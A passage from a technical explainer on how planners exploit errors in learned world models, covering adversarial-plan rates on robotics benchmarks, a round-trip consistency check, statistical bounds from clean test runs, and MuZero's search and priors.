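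One experiment shows that why planning fails depends on the quality of the model as well as the task. It kept the Push-T problems and the planner fixed and stored the predictor's numbers at decreasing precision. At full precision, overrated plans accounted for 22% of DINO-WM's failures on a set of development problems. The share rose to 80% at 6 bits per number and 100% at 3 bits. Degrading the model alone can therefore change the main cause of failure from missing good plans to picking overrated ones.

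### Looking for warning signs in the prediction

Executing plans takes a lot of resources, so it would help to detect adversarial plans beforehand. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. The later plan for each problem either still worked or had become adversarial. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

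The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance, at 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. These results are poor because the search has already selected plans whose predicted final states resemble the goal, which is an ordinary, familiar scene. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image is.

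Novelty scores may still be useful inside the search. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct familiar latent states and added its reconstruction error at every predicted step to the planner's cost. On tasks with rope, cloth and loose particles, the final scenes were closer to the goal than with DINO-WM alone. The averages cover only five scenes per task, and they deliberately trained the world model on small sets of random actions, which probably left more unfamiliar states for the penalty to keep the planner away from. A useful penalty is also easier to build than a useful alarm, because it only has to shift the ranking of candidate plans for one problem, while an alarm needs a threshold that separates good plans from bad ones across all problems.

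At least on Wall, the planned actions are slightly more useful than the predictions for detecting adversarial plans. Some adversarial plans there contain larger actions than any in the training data, and the share of such actions in a plan had an AUROC of 0.63. Clipping every action to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom it cut the rate from 7% to 1%, but success fell from 77% to 70%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions in CEM's plans for Cube were out of range before clipping, so the failing plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

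The models can still rank some plans better than chance. Liu and colleagues gave one AntMaze model eight candidate plans at a time and compared its ranking with the executed results. The model picked the best plan 27% of the time when the candidates were recorded actions from the training data, but only 12% of the time when they were the winners of eight separate gradient searches. A random pick would be right 12.5% of the time. A model can therefore rank recorded behaviour fairly well but perform at about chance on plans that its own planner has optimised, and validation on recordings can't reveal this. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) therefore measures prediction error separately on recorded trajectories and planner-selected actions, and reports a large gap on Push-T and Cube.

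### The labelling error behind the failures on Wall

Wall had the highest adversarial rates, which Tian and colleagues attributed to the faulty training data described earlier, in which the stored positions showed half as much movement as the images. The model learned from both and predicted about half the true change in position for a given action. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

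Correcting the faulty positions confirmed that they were the cause. Fine-tuning on positions corrected with the simulator cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success rate from 39% to 82%. Positions read from the images worked just as well, with an adversarial rate of 3% and a success rate of 85%. Extra training alone didn't help much. On a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 42% success with the faulty positions and 84% with the corrected ones.

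This is a good argument for running a planner against its model, because the model's validation loss had looked normal. The failing plans showed that something was wrong, but people still had to find the cause. Tian and colleagues report no such cause for the failures on Cube or Reacher.

The discovery also narrows the overall result somewhat, because four of the seven combinations with high rates involve Wall. Terver and colleagues trained JEPA-WM on the Wall data released with DINO-WM, so both models probably learned from the same faulty positions. The evidence that planners exploit other kinds of errors comes from LeWM on Cube and Reacher.

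A second correction did not lower CEM's adversarial rate. The released TwoRoom model contained badly estimated normalisation statistics. Re-estimating them cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, an increase small enough to be chance.

### The round-trip check

A plan contains a list of actions and a prediction of their effects, and the two should agree. If the commands add up to a move of 2 metres but the predicted states show a move of 1.4 metres, the prediction is suspect, and the mismatch is visible without running a trial. Tian and colleagues based a repair on this idea. They trained a small network on real image pairs from the world model's training data to estimate the action that leads from one latent state to the next. During the search, they applied this network to the predicted states of every candidate plan and penalised disagreement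 with the planned actions.

There is a complication. These world models predict only one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. A step left followed by a step forward ends in the same place as a step forward followed by a step left. Two states can therefore reveal at most the sum of the actions between them. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a version that tried to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average. The check therefore compares sums:

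r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

Here a is the plan, H is its number of blocks (five), ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted states before and after block t, s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in the block, and g is the network's estimate of that sum. If one block's actions add up to 2.0 and the network estimates 1.4, that block contributes (2.0 − 1.4)² = 0.36. If the network's estimates for the other four blocks are exact, r is 0.36/5 = 0.072.

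The planner then minimises an adjusted cost:

c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r(a)

The first term is the ordinary predicted cost. The ratio of standard deviations, computed over the current round's candidates, puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values, using about 50 separate problems for each task.

The penalty only has to make an adversarial plan score worse than a genuine one; it doesn't have to classify plans as adversarial. Suppose the genuine plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and the adversarial one 0.1, while their values of the consistency term r are 0.1 and 0.5. The adversarial plan's predicted cost is 0.2 lower but its r is 0.4 higher, so the genuine plan scores better if the total weight on r is more than 0.5.

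On Wall with DINO-WM, the check raised CEM's success from 39% to 76% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. This closes most of the gap with the model that has corrected positions, although the check uses no information about the labelling error. MPPI's success rose from 24% to 55% on the same model and from 56% to 94% on JEPA-WM. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79% with CEM and from 62% to 72% with MPPI. Training the extra network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and planning took 0.2% and 3.1% longer. ACID, an earlier method that compares single actions instead of sums, reached 64% success on Wall and 71% on Cube in the same tests.

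The other two planners with high adversarial rates gained little. Success for CEM with JEPA-WM on Wall rose from 71% to 75%. On Reacher, the adversarial rate was 47%, but success rose only from 37% to 41%. Reacher's actions are torques on the arm's joints, and their effects don't simply add up within a block.

The check brought no significant gain in the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and success often fell. It dropped from 67% to 52% for CEM with JEPA-WM on Push-T, and from 100% to 92% for CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze. The penalty can do little for a planner that seldom loses a good plan, and it may push the planner away from plans that work. It makes sense to measure the adversarial rate first and add the check only where the rate is high.

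The check also compares the model's predictions only with what a network learned from the same data. On Wall, the model was wrong about how far an action moves the agent, and comparing actions with movement can expose that kind of mistake. The docking robot's model instead predicts that a robot crossing at 3.1 metres will keep moving at the normal speed. The commands and predicted movement would agree perfectly, so the plan would probably pass, and only a trial would show that the door frame is in the way.

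### How replanning and early stopping hide the failures

The released test procedure for DINO-WM on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan. Under that procedure, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. The 88% result alone gives little reason to suspect that the same planner and model fail on 61% of the problems when given a single attempt with a 30-round search.

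The procedure hides the problem in two ways. The search stops just before its plans start to get worse, and the second plan makes up for many failures of the first, which succeeded only 54% of the time. On Cube, replanning hid less, raising CEM's success rate from 64% to 70%. The check raised it further to 81%.

Stopping the search early may have inflated other published results too. According to one appendix of *LeWorldModel*, Maes and colleagues ran CEM for 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks, but another appendix lists 30 for every task. If the first appendix is right, the published results for Cube and TwoRoom come from searches a third as long as those in which Tian and colleagues found that working plans were lost.

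Stopping the planner early clearly beats searching to the end on Wall, but it recovers only some of the lost plans. With the best stopping round chosen in hindsight, CEM solved 56% of the Wall problems, or about 83, although it had found a working plan for 122 at some point. The search finds and loses good plans at different rounds on different problems, so no single stopping time keeps them all. On Cube, stopping at the best round solved 68% of the problems, compared with 79% when running all 30 rounds with the round-trip check.

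### From a simulator to a physical robot

Measuring the adversarial rate takes many trials. For CEM on Wall, executing the plan after each of 30 rounds on 148 problems means 4,440 trials. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test, which still means 1,500 trials. At two minutes each, these would take 50 hours on a physical robot if nothing breaks. Executing the plan only after every fifth round would cut this to 300 trials, but testers would miss good plans that last only a few rounds and so underestimate the rate.

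Tian and colleagues had a nearly perfect reference, because the simulator defines success and can return to exactly the same start. A physical robot never starts in quite the same place twice, so if the plan from round 8 works and the plan from round 30 fails, the search may have made the plan worse, or the first trial may have been lucky. Testers would have to repeat trials to find out. Tian and colleagues also ran the planner only once per problem, and results can vary considerably between searches. When Liu and colleagues ran the same AntMaze search three times from the same starts, 48% of the 50 tasks were solved in some runs and not in others.

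It isn't clear how the rates would change outside these small tasks, most of which involve moving a dot or a block on a flat surface, with plans of 25 actions. Jia and colleagues tested two models trained on recordings of real robots, one with a billion parameters, in a more realistic setting, a detailed simulation of a kitchen. Every failure they diagnosed there was an overrated plan. But the tasks were so easy that a robot that stood still would have passed 69 of the 90, so the result is better evidence of what kind of failure to expect than of how often to expect it.

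## What does a passed check prove about the deployed planner?

Suppose the docking robot passes its check: in every trial, it ended up where the model predicted. In deployment, the robot will face new starts and goals and make far more trips than the testers ran. To judge what the trials imply about those trips, the testers need to know which model errors the trials could have exposed and how high the failure rate could still be when every trial has passed.

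### Which errors change a policy's value

Treat the planner and its model as a single policy. (If the planner executes several actions before replanning, the rest of the current plan counts as part of the state.) Write V(s) for the true value of following this policy from state s, and V̂(s) for the value the model predicts. Each is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

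V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]

V̂(s) = r(s) + γE[V̂(ŝ′)]

Here r(s) is the reward for the action the policy takes in s, s′ is the state the robot really reaches next, and ŝ′ is the next state according to the model. As before, E is the average over any randomness and γ is the discount factor. Subtract the first line from the second, then add and subtract γE[V̂(s′)]:

V̂(s) − V(s) = γG(s) + γE[V̂(s′) − V(s′)], where G(s) = E[V̂(ŝ′)] − E[V̂(s′)]

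G(s) is the one-step prediction error. It measures how much better the predicted next state is than the real one, by the future value that the model assigns to each. The last term is the original gap again, one real step later. Expanding that term in the same way, step after step, gives

V̂(s₀) − V(s₀) = γE[G(s₀) + γG(s₁) + γ²G(s₂) + …] = γ/(1 − γ) × E_ρ[G]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the robot really visits. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). E_ρ is therefore a weighted average over the visited states, in which early visits count for more.

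Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) call this identity the telescoping lemma in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. The identity is exact and is related to the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error in a policy's estimated value when the model is wrong.

The misplaced door frame is a simple example. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is −1 for every step before the robot docks. When the robot stands at the frame, its model predicts that one more step will take it to the dock, so the predicted value is −1. In reality the frame blocks the robot and it tries the same step forever, so the true value is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, and the gap is 9. The identity gives the same answer. Under the model, the predicted next state (the dock) has value 0 and the real one (still at the frame) has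 value −1, so G is 1 at the only state the robot ever visits, and the gap is γ/(1 − γ) × 1 = 9.

An error that doesn't change the predicted future value adds nothing to the gap, so G is 0 if the model is wrong only about the colour of the wall behind the dock. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song et al., 2023) gives a small example in which one fork decides whether the agent ends up in a bad state. A model that is wrong only at the fork has a lower average prediction error than one that is wrong everywhere else, but is worse for planning.

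Testers can also use the identity to locate a fault. If nothing is random, the terms from a single trial add up exactly to that trial's gap, so the largest term marks the step where the prediction contributed most to the gap. To compute the terms, testers run the planner inside the model from each state the robot reached, which takes computing time but no further trials. Large errors can still produce a small total, because a step the model overrates can cancel one it underrates, so it is safer to look at the size of each term.

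*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) gives a reversed form of the identity, which averages over the states the policy visits in the model and weights the errors by true value. In the example, the imagined robot visits the frame once and then stays at the dock. The true values of the two states are −10 and 0, so the error is 10, and discounting it by one step gives 9 again. This version suits methods that penalise doubtful predictions before any trials have been run, because model rollouts supply the states. But the true values are unknown, so these methods must use a cautious bound instead. Luo and colleagues' version is more practical for a check, because the trials supply the real states and the model supplies the predicted values.

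### One policy's states and another's

The identity includes only the states that the policy actually visits. If the model is accurate there, it predicts the policy's value correctly, however wrong it is about the rest of the building. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) uses this to prove a version of the simulation lemma that requires the model to be accurate only in a region that the policy seldom leaves.

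For the same reason, a model's accuracy on the states one policy visits doesn't show that it is accurate on the states another policy visits. If the second policy differs only slightly from the first, the check still gives some assurance, but not much. Luo and colleagues' bound for a nearby policy adds a term equal to the difference between the two policies multiplied by the size of the state space and by 2(γ/(1 − γ))². This last factor is 162 when γ is 0.9 and 19,602 when γ is 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same problem for validation on recorded data, where the bound on the value error includes a term for the divergence between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data.

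A passed check also doesn't show that the planner performs well. Vemula and colleagues split the gap between a planner's real performance and that of the best policy into three parts: the planner's shortfall inside the model, the model's errors on the states the planner visits, and the model's errors on the states the best policy visits. Trials of the planner cover only the errors on the states it visits. If the model wrongly shows a shortcut as blocked, the robot takes a longer route, arrives when predicted, and passes the check.

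### What a run of clean trials allows

The identity concerns averages over all the starts the planner will face, while testers see only a sample. If the planner fails on a share p of problems, the chance that n independent problems all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the short form to surgeons as a caution when a report lists no complications and the sample is larger than 30.

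| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 10,000 deployments | Robot time at two minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 hours |

So 300 clean runs are consistent with 100 failures in 10,000 trips. That rate may be acceptable if a failure means a late arrival, but not if it means a fall down a staircase. The same bound applies to the best results from the released world models. Tian and colleagues found that CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved on PointMaze and none of the 46 on Push-T, but the true rates of such losses could still be about 6% on PointMaze and 6.5% on Push-T.

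The 95% is the chance that the test catches a planner that fails on 1% of problems. Such a planner still has a 5% chance of passing all 300 test problems. The chance of a misleading pass grows if a team keeps changing the planner and testing it again. If ten successive versions all fail on 1% of problems, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes, so a report on the version that passed should also mention the versions that failed the test.

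Extending a test has a similar effect. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies policies without looking inside them, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. (At 95% confidence it takes 59.) It recommends adding episodes only while the early results are promising, which saves episodes, but the formula assumes that testers fix the number beforehand. To show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, testers can plan for 299 episodes with no failures or 473 with at most one. If they plan for 299 and extend to 473 after seeing one failure, a planner with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

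*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input produces a new failure. Testing stops once the bound is low enough, and the bound stays valid even though testers decide during testing when to stop. It doesn't cover failures that testers have already seen, so the robot could meet this standard and still hit the same door frame every day. Like 3/n, the method assumes that problems are drawn independently from a single distribution.

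Test runs can easily fail to be independent. For example, testers might run the planner 30 times from each of ten starts and report 300 runs without a failure. If the start largely determines whether the planner fails, they have effectively tested only ten problems, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

### When failures are too rare to sample

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models, but the arithmetic applies to any independent trials. If someone considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 trials without a failure should lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to 44%. A given number of clean trials is therefore much weaker evidence against rare failures than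 against common ones.

Kaur's remedy is a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. If a procedure would provoke a failure in an unsafe system 90% of the time and in a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean result is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean ordinary trials when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. For the robot, this could mean deliberately starting it close to the frame. But the share of failures on hand-picked problems no longer estimates the failure rate on ordinary trips.

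### Conditions for carrying the result over to deployment

The bound applies to the deployed robot only if testers drew their problems from the same distribution of starts and goals that the robot will face, and ran the same planner with the same search budget. The reference must also be correct. If all 300 runs took place in a simulator, the bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator.

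"The same planner" includes its world model, its score and the software around it. Any update restarts the count, even one that corrects a known error, because the new version may visit different states. Testers also need problems that nobody used to tune the planner. One of Kaur's conditions is that a system should pass because of a real property it has, not because it has learned to pass. Engineers would violate this condition if they used the test problems to choose a penalty weight.

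The search budget can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the planner searches until a time limit runs out, a faster processor gives it more rounds and a busy one gives it fewer. On Wall, CEM's success rate halved between 11 rounds and 60.

Starts and goals also change after deployment. For example, trips in the dark might make up 2% of the tests but 20% of the robot's trips in deployment. After 300 clean runs, a 1% failure rate is still possible, and all of those failures could be on dark trips. Since dark trips are ten times as common in deployment, the overall failure rate in deployment could reach 10%. If the tests included no dark trips, they set no limit on how often such trips fail.

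Even if nobody changes the robot or its tasks, the world may respond to the robot. Researchers call this performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues on predictive models whose deployment changes the data they predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the idea to policies, which can change the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. A policy rule based on an estimated model can fail once people adapt to the rule.

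A hospital might test one docking robot and then buy 50. The doorway that was always clear in the trials now has a queue of robots in front of it, and the world model's training data contains no queues. People's behaviour changes more slowly. Once the staff learn that the robots keep to the right, they may start leaving trolleys on the left. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models such changes by letting each period's environment depend on the deployed policy and the previous environment. In that setting, a first week without errors is weak evidence about the tenth. Engineers often respond by retraining repeatedly, but each retrained planner needs its own check. To detect these changes before deployment, testers would need a trial long enough and large enough to cause them.

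### Every imperfect model ranks some policies wrongly

A passed check may seem to conflict with a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which appeared in May 2026. Write J(π) for the true value of policy π, averaged over starts, and Ĵ(π) for its predicted value. In this notation, a model is exploitable on a set of policies if two of them, π and π′, satisfy

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

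The paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies that contains an open subset, not only among policies that may change over time. A subset is open if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to the action probabilities produces another policy in the subset. The exceptions are again identical rankings and a value that is the same for every policy.

This includes the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. It also includes the set of all policies within a given margin of the best, however small, so designers can't avoid the theorem by considering only good policies. Considering only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state doesn't help either.

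The proof uses gradients. At any policy, the gradient of the true value is the direction of change that raises that value fastest, and the predicted value has its own gradient. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some change to the policy lowers one value and raises the other. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y. The true value rises by 1 per unit of x and doesn't depend on y, while the predicted value rises by 0.8 per unit of x and 0.6 per unit of y. Lowering x by 0.05 and raising y by 0.10 lowers the true value by 0.05 and raises the predicted value by 0.02, so the policies before and after this change are a reversed pair.

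The two gradients might instead point the same way throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in one small region determine its values everywhere. The gradients would then point the same way at every policy, and the model would rank all policies correctly, which is one of the exceptions.

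### How far ahead a planner can safely look

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the same paper calls a model ε-exploitable only if, for some pair of policies, one policy's true value is higher than the other's by more than ε but its predicted value is lower by more than ε. If the model's prediction of every policy's value is off by at most B, these two differences can add up to at most 2B. They must total more than 2ε for the model to be ε-exploitable, which is impossible when B is no greater than ε.

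The worst-case form of the simulation lemma supplies B. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The original lemma gives B = γδ/(1 − γ)². With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this is 99, which is almost useless because no policy can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that this calculation lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead tracked how much of the predicted and true distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, and obtained

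B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the same case, this bound is 49.7. There is a pair of models whose values differ by exactly this much, so no smaller bound holds in general.

Setting B equal to ε and solving for 1/(1 − γ) gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the planner. If it is no greater than H, no two policies form a reversal larger than ε. For a model error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, which is half the largest reward for a single step,

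H = [1.5 + √(0.25 + 200)] / 2 ≈ 7.8 steps.

Cutting the model error tenfold, to 0.001, extends the safe horizon to only 23 steps. The plans in the tests on Wall are 25 actions long, and an effective horizon of 25 would require a model error below about 0.00085.

The larger problem is that δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those the planner never reaches. The robot's model assigns probability 1 to free passage at 3.1 metres, where the door frame always blocks the robot, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1.5 steps. The safe horizon would be the same even if the robot always crossed in the middle of the doorway.

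The problem is even worse for models that predict a single next state, because a prediction that is a millimetre off counts as completely wrong under δ. Luo and colleagues' bound avoids this by measuring the distance between predicted and real states, but it assumes that nearby states have similar predicted values. That assumption fails at a door frame, where a few centimetres separate a short trip from a collision. Trials also can't establish δ, because they sample only the states the robot visits.

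### Why a planner may never find a reversed pair

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but the proof uses both the true and predicted gradients to construct it, and a planner has only the predicted one. In the example with x and y, a planner that follows its own gradient might raise x by 0.08 and y by 0.06, which raises the predicted value by 0.10 and the true value by 0.08. The planner has improved the policy, even though a reversed pair exists nearby. Following the predicted gradient lowers the true value only where the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which may happen after the early rounds of search have used up the real improvements.

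Many reversed pairs also have no effect on the planner's choice. The model may rank two bad ways of driving into a far corner in the wrong order, but the planner will choose neither. And if both policies in a reversed pair have true values within 0.1 of the best, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.1. The near-optimal part of the theorem therefore guarantees that reversals exist among good policies, but not that any of them causes a large loss.

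A search also compares finitely many plans, such as CEM's 9,000, whereas an open subset contains infinitely many policies. For finite sets, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which conditions prevent reversals, and gives an example of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly cover models that work from camera images.

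DINO-WM is surely an imperfect model of both PointMaze and Wall, and it probably ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order on each. But the planner lost working plans only on Wall, and it took trials to tell the two cases apart.

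## Do samples of the planner's proposals, or shorter searches, reach the plans it will choose?

The checks so far run the planner's full search, often thousands of rollouts, before every trial. One faster check skips the search and tests plans drawn straight from the proposal distribution. Another stops the search early. These checks are not necessarily on-policy, even though the tested plans come from the planner, because the robot executes only the plan that the full search selects. That plan may be unlike nearly everything the planner proposed at the start.

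### One bad proposal in 10,000

Suppose again that one plan in 10,000 exploits a fault, and that the model predicts a better outcome for such a plan than for any other. Testers who carry out 1,000 random proposals have a 9.5% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.9999^1,000). A planner that ranks 10,000 proposals on each trip has a 63% chance of including a plan that exploits it, and will always choose such a plan over the others because its predicted outcome is better. The robot therefore fails on 63% of its trips.

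By the 3/n rule, testing 1,000 random proposals without a failure still allows a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the 10,000 proposals that this planner ranks would almost certainly include a bad one. To show that the planner fails on fewer than 1% of problems, testers would need to test about three million random proposals, or 300 plans that the planner selected, without a failure.

A bad proposal does no harm if the model gives it a poor score. If the model wrongly predicts a gap at the far end of the wall, but going through it would take longer than using the door, the planner will never choose that route. Sampling proposals can therefore also raise false alarms, especially for robots with many joints. Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-JEPA* that a plan drawn from a bell curve sends unrelated random commands to the eight joints of a four-legged robot, so the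 robot twitches instead of walking. Sampling such proposals would mostly test how well the model predicts twitching.

Couso Coddou and colleagues made the first proposals more realistic by having the planner search over learned codes for short action sequences, which a decoder turns into movements like those in the training data. Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. They also prove a bound for a single prediction step:

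average error on first proposals ≤ average error on training data + B√(KL/2)

B is the largest possible error, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the training distribution is from the proposal distribution and is zero when they match. Couso Coddou and colleagues note that the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its proposals. The bound also limits only the average error. If errors range from 0 to 1 and average 0.001, one proposal in 1,000 could have an error of 1, and a round of 300 proposals would have a 26% chance of including such a proposal.

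### How refitting changes the odds

The 63% figure assumes that all 10,000 proposals come from one distribution, but CEM moves its distribution after every round. To see the effect, let a plan be a single number, drawn at first from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's score rises with the number, but in reality every plan above 2.5 fails. The planner keeps the best tenth of its proposals, as CEM does when it keeps 30 of 300. With large samples, the search goes like this:

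| Round | Mean of proposals | Standard deviation | Proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.41 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 4 | 2.77 | 0.07 | over 99.9% |

If the planner stops after two rounds and returns the refitted mean, it chooses 2.48, which works, but after a third round it chooses 2.77, which fails. A check that skipped the third round to save time would therefore pass a planner that always fails.

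Refitting can also move the search away from a fault. If plans fail only above 3.72, one first-round proposal in 10,000 is bad, as in the earlier example. But here the spread shrinks so quickly that the mean levels off at about 2.98, and by the second round fewer than one proposal in a million is bad. The planner would almost never choose a bad plan, unless it returns the best plan it has sampled and drew a bad one in the first round. The share of bad plans among the first proposals is therefore a poor guide to how often a refitting planner will choose one.

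A larger search raised success on Push-T, but on Wall success fell after the 11th round. Testers who run a short search therefore can't assume that a longer one would do better, or that it would do worse.

### What MuZero's model learned

Many planners draw some or all of their proposals from a learned policy, called the policy prior. One of the best known is MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2020 that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its world model predicts rewards, values and the policy's own choices rather than images. At each point in its tree search, MuZero tries the action with the highest value of

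Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the predicted value of action a, P(a) is its probability under the prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that point. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favours actions that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues studied how accurate this kind of model is when the search leaves the prior's usual choices. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

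For the agents' own behaviour, the model's predictions were almost exact over a few steps and got worse over more steps. He and colleagues then tested every possible action sequence of a given length, such as all 256 sequences of eight left or right pushes in Cart Pole. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. This held in all three tasks and throughout training, and seemed to become clearer as training went on.

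Another test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, so searching harder in an early model may not identify a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps.

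To find out how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They repeated both searches with the real game in place of the learned model. They also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random rollouts, so that the results would depend on the model. With the uniform prior and the learned model, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, enough search beat the prior alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout.

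The prior helped partly by keeping the search in regions where the model was accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, prediction errors were smaller for sequences searched under the learned prior than for those searched under the uniform one. The study is limited as evidence about model exploitation because it covers only three simple games without randomness. It also measures the size of the errors but not their direction, and exploitation involves only errors that make a plan look better than it is. The study does show that sampling from the prior is a weak test, because the samples come mostly from the region where the model is most accurate.

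### Weakening the prior or lengthening the search

Under MuZero's formula, a fault can stay hidden until a setting changes. For example, suppose the docking robot can choose the doorway or the phantom gap beside it. The model correctly values the doorway at 0.8 and wrongly values the gap at 0.9. The prior, trained on successful trips, gives the gap a probability of 1%. In this example, c is 1.25 and an untried action has a Q of 0.

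At first, the search tries only the doorway. After n tries, the gap's total is 1.25 × 0.01 × √n, while the doorway's is a little over 0.8. The gap's total exceeds the doorway's after about 4,300 tries, and the search tries the gap for the first time. The model returns 0.9, so every try for a long time after that goes to the gap. After about 8,600 tries, the search has tried the gap more often than the doorway. MuZero picks its actions by these counts, so the robot usually drives into the frame. A check with 1,000 tries per decision would never have evaluated the gap.

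Weakening the prior has the same effect as a longer search. If someone raises the gap's probability from 1% to 5%, for example to make the robot more flexible, the search first reaches the gap after about 200 tries.

Longer searches have had mixed effects. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) took MuZero agents trained with 10 to 50 simulations per decision and let them use up to 625. At 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the original number. Scores rose slightly on two tasks and fell on a small maze game called Minipacman, with no overall effect on the other tasks.

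Removing the prior hurt performance much more. Performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which expands actions in order without using the prior. It collapsed even when this search used the game's own simulator instead of the learned model, so errors in predicting the next state can't be the whole explanation. They suspect the value function, which estimates the reward still to come at the point where the search stops, and which is probably less accurate after actions that are unlikely under the prior. Checking only next-state predictions would miss this kind of error.

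### When the planner and its prior drift apart

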